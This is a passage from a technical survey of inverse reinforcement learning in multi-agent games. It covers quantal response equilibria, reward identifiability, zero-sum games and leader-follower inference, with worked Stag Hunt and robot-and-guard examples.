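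$$u_1^2+u_2^2+w(u_1-2)^2+w(u_1+u_2-6)^2.$$

The observer sees it move by 2 each time. Setting the derivative with respect to $u_2$ to zero gives $4-4w=0$, so $w=1$. The derivative with respect to $u_1$ gives the same equation. The second robot's weights come from its own derivatives in the same way.

Here there are two equations and only one unknown, so the equations also test the model. If no single weight satisfied both, the observer could choose the weight that minimizes their errors, and a large remaining error would suggest that the cost function or the equilibrium concept is wrong. When the observations are noisy or incomplete, the observer can instead estimate the weights and the trajectory together, requiring the trajectory to satisfy the conditions exactly and stay close to the data.

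The observer needs to know the dynamics and the features of each player's cost, and needs a way to set the scale of the weights. The example fixes the weight on movement at 1, because weights of zero would otherwise satisfy every equation. The calculation also treats the second robot's positions as fixed, even though that robot might have reacted if the first had moved differently.

Zero derivatives show only that small changes don't help. Two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass on the left or the right, and both manoeuvres can satisfy the conditions under the same costs. A clean recording shows which one the cars chose, so the ambiguity does little harm to the inference. The ambiguity matters when the observer uses the inferred costs to predict a new encounter, because a solver whose initial guess has the cars passing on the left will usually return that solution.

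### Assumptions and guarantees

The guarantees in this table hold only if the agents follow the assumed concept and the observer has the listed knowledge.

| Method | Assumed behaviour | Required knowledge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | A controller maximises a weighted sum | Weights, transitions | Observed joint policy is optimal for the inferred sum |
| Lin and colleagues, first three concepts | The named concept | Policies, transitions, concept, prior | Observed policy satisfies the concept |
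| Lin and colleagues, utilitarian equilibria | Correlated or Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Policies, transitions, concept | Observed policy is an equilibrium, though perhaps not the best one |
| Waugh and colleagues | Approximate correlated equilibrium | Features of each outcome | Predicted regret is at most the observed regret, plus sampling error and slack |
| Kuleshov and Schrijvers | Correlated equilibrium | Equilibrium, structure of the game | Consistent utilities in polynomial time |
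| MA-GAIL | Nash equilibrium | Demonstrations, simulator | No usable reward |
| MA-AIRL | Unique LSBRE | Demonstrations, simulator | Pseudolikelihood is correct with unlimited data; none for the adversarial approximation |
| MAMQL | Boltzmann responses to the others' average behaviour | Demonstrations, simulator | Constraints on the averaged reward only |
| Goktas and colleagues | Nash equilibrium | Equilibrium, payoffs and their gradients | Payoffs that nearly explain the equilibrium, in polynomial time |
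| Inverse dynamic games | Open-loop Nash equilibrium | Dynamics, cost features, trajectory | No small change to one player's controls helps, to first order |

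## What noisy equilibrium play reveals about rewards

An observer who sees two hunters choose Stag every time learns only that neither of them would gain by switching. If the hunters sometimes choose Hare by mistake, how often they do so also shows how much reward they lose by it, as it did for the single robot. In a game, though, this loss depends on what the other players are doing, and they make mistakes too.

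### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took the statistical models that economists use for individual choices and applied them to games. Each player chooses better actions more often and expects the others to do the same. In the usual version, player 1's policy $\mu$ and player 2's policy $\nu$ satisfy

$$\mu(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta_1\bar Q^1(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta_1\bar Q^1(s,a')}},\qquad \bar Q^1(s,a)=\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,Q^1(s,a,b),$$

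together with the same formula for player 2 with the roles exchanged. Each policy appears in the formula for the other, and a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a pair that satisfies both.

Freihaut and Ramponi derive the same formula from the entropy-regularised game. At every step, each player receives the reward plus a bonus of $-\lambda\ln\mu(a\mid s)$ for unpredictability. The best response is then the formula above with $\beta=1/\lambda$.

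In the one-shot Stag Hunt, two stag hunters earn 3 each, two hare hunters earn 1 each, and mismatched hunters earn 0. With $\beta=1$ for both players, each chooses Stag 94% of the time. Against such a partner, Stag earns 2.82 on average and Hare earns 0.06. The difference of 2.76 gives odds of $e^{2.76}$, or about 16 to 1, in favor of Stag, which matches the 94%. An observer who knows $\beta$ can work backwards from the 94% to the difference of 2.76.

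### The averaged reward

The same calculation works in longer games. Let $V(s)=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_a e^{\beta\bar Q(s,a)}$, which is player 1's value including future entropy bonuses. The QRE formula then becomes $\mu(a\mid s)=e^{\beta(\bar Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. Taking logarithms and writing $\bar Q$ as the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state gives

$$\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)R(s,a,b)=\tfrac1\beta\ln\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s').$$

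The left side is player 1's reward averaged over the opponent's policy. The observer can estimate everything on the right except $V$. In a one-shot game, $V$ is a constant, so the observer can recover the averaged reward up to that constant. In a longer game, every choice of $V$ gives an averaged reward that fits the data. This is the shaping ambiguity of single-agent IRL.

The rewards of individual joint actions remain undetermined, because there are more of them than equations. Freihaut and Ramponi show exactly how much freedom is left. Call the right side of the equation $K(s,a)$. Then

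$$R(s,a,b)=\frac{1}{\nu(b\mid s)}\Big(K(s,a)-\sum_{b'\ne b}\nu(b'\mid s)R(s,a,b')\Big).$$

For each state and each of player 1's actions, the observer can choose arbitrary rewards for all but one of the opponent's actions, and this formula then determines the remaining reward.

In the Stag Hunt, let $x$ be Stag's advantage over Hare against a stag hunter, and $y$ Hare's advantage over Stag against a hare hunter. With $\beta=1$ for both players, the observer learns that

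$$0.94x-0.06y=2.76.$$

The true values, 3 and 1, satisfy this equation, but so do 2.87 and −1, which describe a game where Stag is better whatever the partner does. The noise does make it much less plausible that the hunters want to avoid each other, because $x$ would then be zero or negative and $y$ would have to be below −46. An observer who knows that no payoff is that large can rule this out, but could not do so from exact equilibrium play.

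### Two hunters who make different mistakes

The Freihaut and Ramponi preprint of February 2025 has an example in which noise reveals more. Both hunters have the same payoffs, and the observer knows this, but player 1 is noisier, with $\beta=0.5$ against player 2's $\beta=1$. (The preprint calls these numbers entropy weights, but its probabilities are correct only if they are values of $\beta$. It also gives one payoff difference the wrong sign. The calculation below corrects both.)

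If player 1 chooses Stag with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, the equilibrium conditions are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=0.5\,(4q-1),\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=4p-1.$$

The solution is $p\approx0.784$ and $q\approx0.894$. The observer sees these frequencies, divides each log-odds by the player's $\beta$, and gets two equations:

$$0.894x-0.106y=2.58,\qquad 0.784x-0.216y=2.14.$$

Solving the two equations gives $x=3$ and $y=1$, up to rounding. Two equations are enough only because the payoffs are symmetric; otherwise each player would have their own $x$ and $y$. The hunters must also differ in how noisy they are, because with equal $\beta$ they choose Stag equally often and the two equations become identical.

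The result is sensitive to sampling error because the two equations are similar. Suppose the observer watches 100 rounds and sees player 1 choose Stag 74 times instead of 78, an error of about one standard deviation. The solution becomes $x\approx2.1$ and $y\approx-2.3$, and the observer concludes that both hunters prefer Stag even with a partner who hunts hares.

Even with perfect data, an observer can't recover all of the payoffs. The numbers $x$ and $y$ compare player 1's actions while the partner's action stays fixed, so they don't measure how much player 1 benefits from the partner's choice. If we subtract 3 from each player's payoff whenever the partner hunts the stag, two stag hunters get 0 each and two hare hunters get 1 each, but $x$, $y$ and everyone's behaviour stay the same. An observer of this one-shot game therefore can't tell which convention is better for the hunters.

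### The shape of the noise

All these calculations use the exponential formula to convert frequencies into payoffs. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) uses a more general definition of QRE, in which each player adds a random error with mean zero to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The exponential formula follows if the errors are independent draws from one extreme value distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors may have different distributions for different actions, QRE can explain any behaviour in any one-shot game where every action has positive probability, even if the errors must be independent across actions.

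Their construction applies to a hunter whose partner always hunts the stag, where Stag earns 3 and Hare earns 0. The hunter overestimates Hare's reward by 4 with probability 0.9 and underestimates it by 36 with probability 0.1, so the error averages zero. When the hunter overestimates it, Hare appears to earn 4, which is more than Stag's 3, so the hunter chooses Hare 90% of the time. An observer who used the exponential formula would conclude that this hunter prefers hares.

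Their theorem is about whether a good fit supports QRE in experiments with known payoffs. For reward inference, it means that the observed frequencies do not constrain the payoffs until the observer restricts the noise. Haile and colleagues point out that the exponential formula does have testable consequences, especially in games with more than two actions per player, and recommend checking how behaviour changes across related games. The example of the two hunters above allows no such check, because the observer has used both equations to find the two unknowns.

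### Is the equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi turn to QRE mainly to avoid the equilibrium selection problem. They state that entropy regularisation leaves a single equilibrium, citing Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*. The Stag Hunt shows that this isn't true in general. When both hunters have the same $\beta$, they must choose Stag with the same probability $p$ in equilibrium, and

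$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(4p-1).$$

| $\beta$ of both hunters | Equilibrium probability of Stag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.008, 0.17 or 1.00 |

The extra equilibria appear when $\beta$ exceeds about 3.59. As $\beta$ grows further, the three solutions approach the game's three Nash equilibria.

Every game with finitely many actions has a QRE, but Leonardos and colleagues' uniqueness theorem covers only weighted zero-sum polymatrix games in which every player chooses with some noise. In these games, each player plays a two-player game with each neighbour in a network, and the players' total payoffs, with suitable positive weights, always sum to zero. They also proved that, under these conditions, players who learn by a standard form of Q-learning converge to the unique QRE from any starting point at which every action has positive probability. The theorem covers two-player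 zero-sum games, but not the Stag Hunt or most of the other games in which equilibrium selection is a problem.

Enough noise can also make the equilibrium unique. In the Stag Hunt, a small increase in the partner's probability of choosing Stag raises a hunter's own probability by at most $\beta$ times that increase. If the product of the two hunters' $\beta$ values is below 1, these reactions die out and only one equilibrium is possible. The hunters with $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ meet this condition.

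Having several equilibria doesn't invalidate the averaged-reward equation, which holds in each of them. It does affect how much the observer learns. Suppose two hunters with $\beta=5$ have settled on hares and choose Stag 0.8% of the time. Their behaviour gives

$$0.008x-0.992y=-0.97.$$

This fixes $y$ near 1 but barely constrains $x$. Even $x=-10$ fits, with $y=0.9$. The observer is in nearly the same position as one watching an exact Nash equilibrium.

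The problem of choosing among equilibria also returns when someone uses the inferred rewards to predict behaviour. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games the exponential version singles out one Nash equilibrium, found by starting from completely random play and following the solution as $\beta$ increases. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium this procedure selects in two-player, two-action coordination games. In the Stag Hunt, it selects the one where both players hunt the stag. But the analyst is the one using this rule, and a group that already hunts hares with $\beta=5$ has no reason to follow it.

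Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their 10,000 simulations of the four-state game with QRE demonstrations. The inferred rewards created no new pure equilibria and correlated significantly better with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash demonstrations. This improvement doesn't require a unique equilibrium. Noisy players try every action, so their demonstrations provide evidence about every joint action, whereas a pure equilibrium shows only one joint action per state.

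### Rare actions

Noise helps only as far as the observer can measure it. Freihaut and Ramponi bound the effect of estimation errors on the reward of a single joint action. For every reward that fits the true policies and transitions, some reward that fits the estimated ones (marked with hats) satisfies

$$|R-\hat R|\le\frac{2}{\nu(b\mid s)\,\hat\nu(b\mid s)}\Big(\lambda\,\big|\ln\mu(a\mid s)-\ln\hat\mu(a\mid s)\big|+\gamma\max_{b'}\Big|\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\Delta P(s'\mid s,a,b')\Big|+R_{\max}\lVert\nu-\hat\nu\rVert_1\Big),$$

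where $\Delta P$ is the error in the transition probabilities and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The factor of 2 appears in the proof but not in the main text.

The three terms in brackets come from errors in player 1's policy, the transitions and player 2's policy. The proof has a gap in how it separates the last two. Even if the transitions are known exactly, a mistake about player 2's policy changes the transitions that player 1 seems to face, and the bound leaves out this effect. The omission makes no difference in one-shot games, but it can matter when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

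The factor in front is large when player 2 rarely takes action $b$, because the data then contain little evidence about what $b$ is worth to player 1. The factor also makes the bound very loose. In a one-shot game with rewards between −1 and 1, if player 2 chooses a rare action 10% of the time and the observer estimates 11%, the bound allows an error of 3.6, more than the whole range of possible rewards. But if the observer knows player 1's averaged rewards and the rewards for player 2's common action, the error in the reward for the rare action is at most 0.18.

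The bound on the amount of data has a similar dependence. If no action of either player has a probability below $\Delta_{\min}$, the number of samples needed is of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,|A|\,|B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much a player could gain by deviating in the entropy-regularised game, so it is a noisy counterpart of the Nash gap. The bound also assumes that the observer can sample the outcome of any joint action in any state, as in a simulator.

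In games with more players, the product $|A||B|$ becomes a product over all players. Freihaut and Ramponi note that bounds for computing equilibria from known rewards have the same kind of dependence in the worst case.

The rarest action can matter even more. In the Stag Hunt, raising both hunters' $\beta$ from 1 to 2 reduces the probability of Hare from 6% to 0.25%, which makes the factor $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$ about 300,000 times larger. The factor is part of an upper bound, so the method may need much less data than it implies, but it shows why the method suits players who make frequent mistakes.

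### Watching one player against two opponents

In the single-agent setting, observing the same agent in two environments with different dynamics removes the shaping ambiguity. In a game, changing player 1's opponent can have the same effect, because the opponent's policy is part of the dynamics player 1 faces.

Freihaut and Ramponi's theorem concerns player 1 facing opponents $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, with discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. It requires player 1's averaged reward to be the same against both. The observer can then write the averaged-reward equation for each opponent and set the two right sides equal. This leaves linear equations in the unknown values $V_1$ and $V_2$. They determine the averaged reward up to a constant exactly when

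$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1P^{\nu_1}_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2P^{\nu_2}_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^{\nu_1}_{a_{|A|}}&I-\gamma_2P^{\nu_2}_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

Each $P^{\nu}_a$ contains the transition probabilities for action $a$ in the MDP that opponent $\nu$ induces. The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, so the condition leaves one degree of freedom, the constant.

The robot and the guard are an example, if the robot is no longer penalized for bumping into the guard. With $\gamma=0.5$, the shaped reward from the first section changed the reward for trying to enter the dock from 0 to −2. That value is correct if the guard never blocks the doorway. If the guard blocks it half the time, the same shaping would have to change the reward to −1, since only half the attempts lead to the dock. The reward can't be both, so an observer who sees the robot with both guards can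 rule out this shaping. The matrix has rank 3, as the theorem requires for two states.

The requirement of equal averaged rewards is restrictive. It holds when the opponent affects where player 1 goes but not the rewards player 1 receives along the way. If the robot loses 1 for each bump, as in the original example, its averaged reward for trying to enter depends on how often the guard blocks, and the theorem doesn't apply.

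The observer also has to check the rank using estimated transitions. If each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. This singular value is very small when two guards behave almost identically, so the observer then needs very precise estimates.

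### Separable rewards

To get beyond averages, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that player 1's reward is a sum of two parts, one for each player's action:

$$R(s,a,b)=R_A(s,a)+R_B(s,b).$$

Games with such rewards are called linearly separable. The opponent's action adds the same amount to player 1's reward whatever player 1 does. The Stag Hunt isn't separable, because player 1's reward for Stag is 3 higher than for Hare when the partner plays Stag, but 1 lower when the partner plays Hare. The assumption excludes games in which the immediate reward depends on matching the other player's action, but players can still affect each other through the transitions.

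If the observer sees the same opponent policy in two environments with different dynamics, the $R_B$ terms cancel and the single-agent rank condition applies. The observer can then recover the differences in player 1's immediate reward between actions in each state. Because the reward is separable, these differences hold against any opponent, which knowing the averaged reward alone would not guarantee. The observer still cannot separate the level of $R_A$ in each state from the average of $R_B$.

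Freihaut and Ramponi give a condition for recovering both parts from two environments with different opponent policies, but no game can meet it. They fix $R_B$ at zero for one of the opponent's actions and require a larger matrix to have rank $|S|(|B|+1)-1$. (This is the rank in the appendix; the one in the main text exceeds the matrix's number of columns.) Suppose the opponent plays $b_1$ half the time in every state of one environment and three quarters of the time in the other, and player 1 receives a bonus of 4 whenever the opponent plays $b_1$. The bonus adds an average of 2 per step in the first environment and 3 in the second, whatever player 1 does, so it doesn't change player 1's behaviour in either. The observer therefore can't detect it, although it changes the reward by more than a constant. When the opponent's frequencies vary from state to state, a suitable combination of bonuses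 and deductions is also undetectable.

### Zero-sum games

This particular problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because a bonus for player 1 is a loss for player 2. An opponent who lost 4 by playing $b_1$ would play it less often, and the observer would notice. Zero-sum games also have a unique QRE, so the argument for noisy play is strongest for them.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, developed a method for these games. Consider a seeker and a hider who each choose the cellar or the attic. The seeker gains $\theta_1$ for finding the hider in the cellar and $\theta_2$ for finding them in the attic, the hider loses the same amount, and a miss is worth 0 to both. If the seeker picks the cellar with probability $\mu$ and the hider with probability $\nu$, then

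$$\nu\theta_1-(1-\nu)\theta_2=\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu},\qquad \mu\theta_1-(1-\mu)\theta_2=-\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

With $\theta_1=3$, $\theta_2=1$ and $\beta=1$, the seeker picks the cellar 51% of the time and the hider 26%. Solving the two equations with these frequencies recovers $\theta_1=3$ and $\theta_2=1$. Both players have the same $\beta$, but their opposed interests make them choose differently, so the equations differ too.

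If the two places are worth the same, both players choose each place half the time whatever the stakes. The equations then reduce to $\theta_1=\theta_2$, so the observer can't tell how large the stakes are.

In general, if the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, their behaviour gives $m+n-2$ linear equations. Liao and colleagues assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and prove that the weights are identifiable if and only if the equations have rank $d$. This requires $d\le m+n-2$, but the game with equal stakes shows that having enough equations doesn't guarantee rank $d$. When the rank condition holds, the error of the least-squares estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observed rounds.

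When the condition fails, the method returns a confidence set instead of one answer:

1. Estimate both policies from how often the players take each action.
2. Put these estimates into the linear equations.
3. Keep every vector of weights that is not too large and whose total squared error in the equations is below a threshold $\kappa$.
4. Compute the payoffs that each remaining vector implies.

The threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With a suitable $\kappa$, the set contains every feasible vector with high probability, and its distance from the true feasible set shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. For the game with equal stakes, the set narrows to a line segment on which $\theta_1=\theta_2$. Reporting this segment is more honest than reporting a single number, since the segment includes games in which the seeker loses by finding the hider.

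Liao and colleagues tested the method on simulated games with $\beta=0.5$, using between 1,000 and a million rounds and repeating each experiment 100 times. In one game, which had two features, one player had four actions and the other had six. The errors in the estimated weights and payoffs fell at close to the predicted rate. The other game had six actions per player and six features. Its weights were not identifiable, even though there were ten equations for six unknowns. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them converged to the true equilibrium.

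For Markov games, the method first recovers the action values at each time step. It then estimates the transitions and subtracts the expected value of the next state to get the reward. An error in the values at one step therefore carries over into the reward for the step before it, and the reward at a step is identifiable only if the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones. The basic version also needs data from every state. A variant fits feature-based policies by maximum likelihood, so it can share information between states, but it guarantees accuracy only on average over the states the players visit.

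The test had four states, five actions per player, six time steps and two features.

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in equilibrium policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the method is consistent and sample-efficient. The policy errors support this. Ten times the data should divide the error by about 3.2, and it fell by a factor of 2.9. The reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7 and barely improved between 50,000 and 100,000 samples. Spread over the 100 combinations of a state and two actions, the final error is about 0.14 per reward, and the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the rank condition failed at some time step, the reward error would level off like this while the policy error kept falling. Checking only whether the inferred rewards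 reproduce the players' behaviour would not reveal the remaining reward error.

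## The leader-follower assumption and the two-step inference it allows

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the leader first commits to a fixed policy and the follower then responds to it. The model assumes that the follower knows this policy before choosing its own, though if the leader randomises, the follower may not know which action the leader will take.

Let $J_L$ be the leader's expected return and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_L)$ the follower's best response to the policy $\pi_L$. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a commitment

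$$\pi_L^*\in\arg\max_{\pi_L}J_L\big(\pi_L,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_L)\big)$$

and the follower's response to it. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, give the example of two friends who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they eat apart. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium. But if one friend commits to a restaurant, the other can only do worse by going elsewhere, so the leader picks their own favourite and the game has a single Stackelberg equilibrium.

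With several followers, the equilibrium selection problem can return. Once the leader commits, the followers play a game among themselves, which may have several equilibria. Gerstgrasser and Parkes therefore use a definition that includes a rule for which equilibrium the followers reach.

### Committing to a worse action

In the following game the row player leads, and the first number in each cell is the leader's reward.

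| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from Up than from Down, whatever the follower does. If both players choose at the same time, the leader therefore plays Up, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 2. A leader who can commit to an action does better with Down, because the follower then prefers Right and the leader gets 3. Playing Down lowers the leader's payoff by 1, but moving the follower from Left to Right raises it by 2.

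The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays Down with probability $p$, the follower's expected reward is $p$ for Right and $1-p$ for Left, so the follower chooses Right whenever $p$ is above 1/2. The leader then earns $4-p$, which grows as $p$ falls towards 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader's reward depends on how the follower breaks the tie.

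There are two conventions for how the follower breaks ties. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, it breaks them in the leader's favour, so the half-half mixture earns the leader 3.5. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, it breaks them against the leader, and the same mixture earns 1.5. Under the weak convention this game has no best commitment, since the leader can improve on any $p$ above 1/2 by moving a little closer to 1/2. But the leader loses very little by avoiding the tie, because playing Down 51% of the time earns 3.49 under either convention.

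### The follower's reward

If the guard in the earlier example is the leader, the inference is no longer circular, because the observer can interpret the robot's behaviour without explaining the guard's. Once the guard commits to a policy, the robot faces a fixed induced MDP, and any single-agent IRL method can infer the robot's reward.

Methods that assume a Nash equilibrium use the same MDP. The leader-follower assumption adds a reason to believe that the robot's expectations are correct, since the robot knew the guard's policy before acting. It also rules out that the robot is acting to change the guard's policy, because that policy is already fixed.

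The observer still learns only what a single agent's behaviour can show. In the Up/Down game, a follower that answers Down with Right reveals that it likes Right at least as much as Left when the leader plays Down. This doesn't determine how the follower would answer Up.

### Why the leader's reward comes second

Suppose an observer sees the leader play Down and the follower play Right, and assumes each action is a best response to the other. The observer will wrongly conclude that when the follower plays Right, Down gives the leader at least as much reward as Up. In fact, Up would give the leader 4 and Down gives 3.

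The leader's choice was optimal in a different sense. For every alternative commitment $\pi_L'$, it satisfies

$$J_L\big(\pi_L,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_L)\big)\ge J_L\big(\pi_L',\mathrm{BR}(\pi_L')\big).$$

The right side contains the follower's responses to commitments that the leader never made. If the leader can commit only to single actions and the follower would have responded to Up with Left, the choice of Down shows that the leader values Down-Right at least as much as Up-Left. This is correct, since the leader's rewards for them are 3 and 2. But if the observer thinks that the follower would have responded to Up with Right, the same choice leads back to the false conclusion that the leader values Down-Right at least as much as Up-Right.

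The observer therefore has to proceed in two steps:

1. Infer the follower's reward from its responses to the commitments that the leader made.
2. Use that reward to predict the responses to other commitments, and find rewards for the leader under which the observed commitment is the best one.

Once the observer has predicted the responses, every condition in the second step is a linear inequality in the leader's rewards, much as in single-agent IRL.

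A mixed commitment can reveal the preference that the choice of Down seemed to contradict. Suppose the observer knows the follower's payoffs and sees the leader commit to playing Up and Down with equal probability and the follower play Right. The follower would also have played Right if the leader had played Down more often. Since the leader didn't do so, it must like Up at least as much as Down when the follower plays Right. An observer who assumed a Nash equilibrium would conclude that the leader is indifferent, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise only between actions they like equally.

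This inference requires knowing exactly where the follower switches, because a small error there can change the leader's inferred preference. Suppose the observer wrongly believes the follower would keep playing Right until Down fell to 40%. The observer would then expect a leader who prefers Up to play Down 40% of the time, and one who prefers Down to play it 100% of the time. Seeing neither, the observer would again conclude that the leader is indifferent.

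The two-step procedure also ignores the leader's choice as evidence about the follower's reward. Suppose the guard wants to keep the robot out of the dock while standing in the doorway as little as possible. The robot, which loses 1 when it bumps into the guard, stays in the hall if the guard blocks at least $d/(1+d)$ of the time, where $d$ is the robot's reward per step on the dock. A guard who knows $d$ will block exactly that often. If the guard blocks half the time and the robot stays put, we can infer from the robot's behaviour only that $d$ is at most 1, but taking the guard's choice into account gives $d = 1$. Using this evidence would make the estimate of the follower's reward depend on assumptions about what the leader wants and knows.

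### Shaping and unseen commitments

A reward that fits the follower's past behaviour may not predict its responses to new commitments. The robot's shaped reward from the first section fits its behaviour when nobody blocks the door. With $\gamma=0.5$, this reward is −2 for entering the dock, 3 for staying there and 4 for leaving.

Now suppose a guard commits to blocking with probability $q$, and bumping into the guard carries no penalty. Under the true reward, the robot keeps trying to enter unless the guard always blocks. Under the shaped reward, each attempt carries a penalty of 2 and has a probability of $1-q$ of reaching a dock with a reward of 6, or 3 after discounting. Trying is worthwhile only if $3(1-q)>2$, so the robot should give up once $q$ exceeds 1/3. A guard that planned with the shaped reward might block 40% of the time and expect the robot to stay away, but a robot acting on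 the true reward would keep trying until it got in.

### Computing the best commitment

Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium is a bilevel problem, because evaluating any leader policy requires solving the follower's problem first. Learning algorithms usually nest two loops, so that after each small change to the leader's policy, the follower trains until it finds its best response.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes show that an optimal solution to the leader's learning problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the followers always reach their best response and the leader is scored only on play against that response. Some published methods lack this guarantee because they stop training the followers too early or count rewards earned while the followers are still learning. They also prove that a leader using reinforcement learning can fail to converge if the followers respond perfectly and immediately. The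 followers' behaviour in one state then depends on what the leader would do in other states, which an ordinary MDP cannot represent. Gerstgrasser and Parkes address this by including the followers' adaptation in the leader's learning problem.

If the follower's response changes smoothly, the leader can instead use a gradient that includes this change, called a hypergradient. Suppose the follower in the Up/Down game uses the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=10$. It plays Right with probability

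$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(2p-1)}},$$

and the leader earns $2-p+2g$ on average. Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives

$$-1+40\,g(1-g).$$

The −1 is the direct effect of playing Down more often, and the other term is the effect of the leader's influence on the follower. At $p=1/2$ the influence term is 10, so the leader gains by playing Down more often. The best commitment is $p\approx0.68$, where the follower plays Right 97% of the time and the leader earns 3.27. The leader goes past 1/2 to make the follower's mistakes rarer. The model needs no tie-breaking convention, because a Boltzmann follower has only one response to each commitment.

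However, gradient ascent finds only local optima. A leader who starts below $p\approx0.32$ has so little influence on the follower that the derivative is negative, so gradient ascent leads to Up and a reward of 2. If the follower best responded exactly, the derivative would be −1 everywhere except at $p=1/2$, where the response jumps.

An outside observer can use the same derivative to infer the leader's reward. Suppose the observer knows that $\beta=10$ and has seen the follower split evenly when $p=0.5$ and play Right 97.4% of the time when $p=0.68$. Let $x$ be Right's advantage for the follower when the leader plays Down, and $y$ Left's advantage when the leader plays Up. The log-odds of Right are $10\,(px-(1-p)y)$, so the two observations give

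$$0.5x-0.5y=0,\qquad 0.68x-0.32y=0.36,$$

and $x=y=1$. With these values, the observer can calculate that raising $p$ by one percentage point from 0.68 would raise the probability of Right by half a point. If the leader chose 0.68 as its best commitment, the loss from the extra Down must equal the gain from the extra Right. If Down costs the leader $k$ and Right adds $h$, whatever the other player does, then $k=0.5h$. The true values are 1 and 2.

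An observer who had seen only the second commitment could have inferred $x=0.53$ and $y=0$, which fit it equally well. Under those values, one more percentage point of probability on Down would raise the probability of Right by only 0.13 points, and the observer would infer that $k=0.13h$. Two follower rewards that fit the observed responses perfectly can therefore lead to estimates of the leader's reward that differ by a factor of nearly four.

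### A leader who doesn't know the follower's reward

Most methods for computing hypergradients assume that the leader knows the follower's reward. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RE-HG, a method for a leader who can only observe the follower's behavior. RE-HG carries out the first step of two-step inference and uses the result to improve the leader's commitment.

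Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the leader's policy, or of an environment that the leader controls. In the notation used here, the hypergradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J_L=\frac{\partial J_L}{\partial\theta}+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma_L^t\,\beta\,B_L(s_t,b_t)\,\nabla_\theta Q_F(s_t,b_t)\Big].$$

The first term is the direct effect. In the second, $B_L(s,b)$ measures how much better the leader does when the follower takes action $b$ in state $s$ than when the follower behaves as usual, and $\nabla_\theta Q_F$ measures how the leader's commitment affects that action's value to the follower. The leader therefore benefits from raising the follower's value for actions that help the leader.

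The change in $Q_F$ depends on the value the follower attaches to each state it might reach. Shaping changes these values, so an IRL estimate can fit the follower's behaviour and still give the leader a wrong gradient, as Kusaka and colleagues show. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect the gradient, because it shifts all the values equally. The leader also does not need to know $\beta$, because the method infers $\beta$ times the reward and the gradient needs only that product.

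To remove the shaping error, the method uses the fact that each update of the leader's policy changes the dynamics that the follower faces. An observer who watches the robot with two different guards can rule out shaped rewards in the same way. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. After update $k$, IRL returns a weight vector $\omega_k$, which may be wrong in any direction that doesn't affect the follower's behaviour. A matrix $C_k$ records the directions that do affect it. It is the covariance, across the follower's possible actions, of the discounted features that each action leads to. The combined estimate $\omega$ solves

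$$\Big(\sum_kC_k\Big)\,\omega=\sum_kC_k\,\omega_k,$$

so each $\omega_k$ counts only in the directions that the follower's behaviour could determine.

They prove that if every $\omega_k$ is an exact IRL solution and the summed matrix has rank $d$, then $\omega$ equals the true weights. If the features can represent a constant reward, rank $d-1$ is enough, and the inferred reward is correct up to a constant. Updates that barely change the dynamics add little new information, so in practice the matrix may be close to failing the rank condition. The leader could choose its commitments to be informative, but RE-HG relies on whatever variety its ordinary updates produce.

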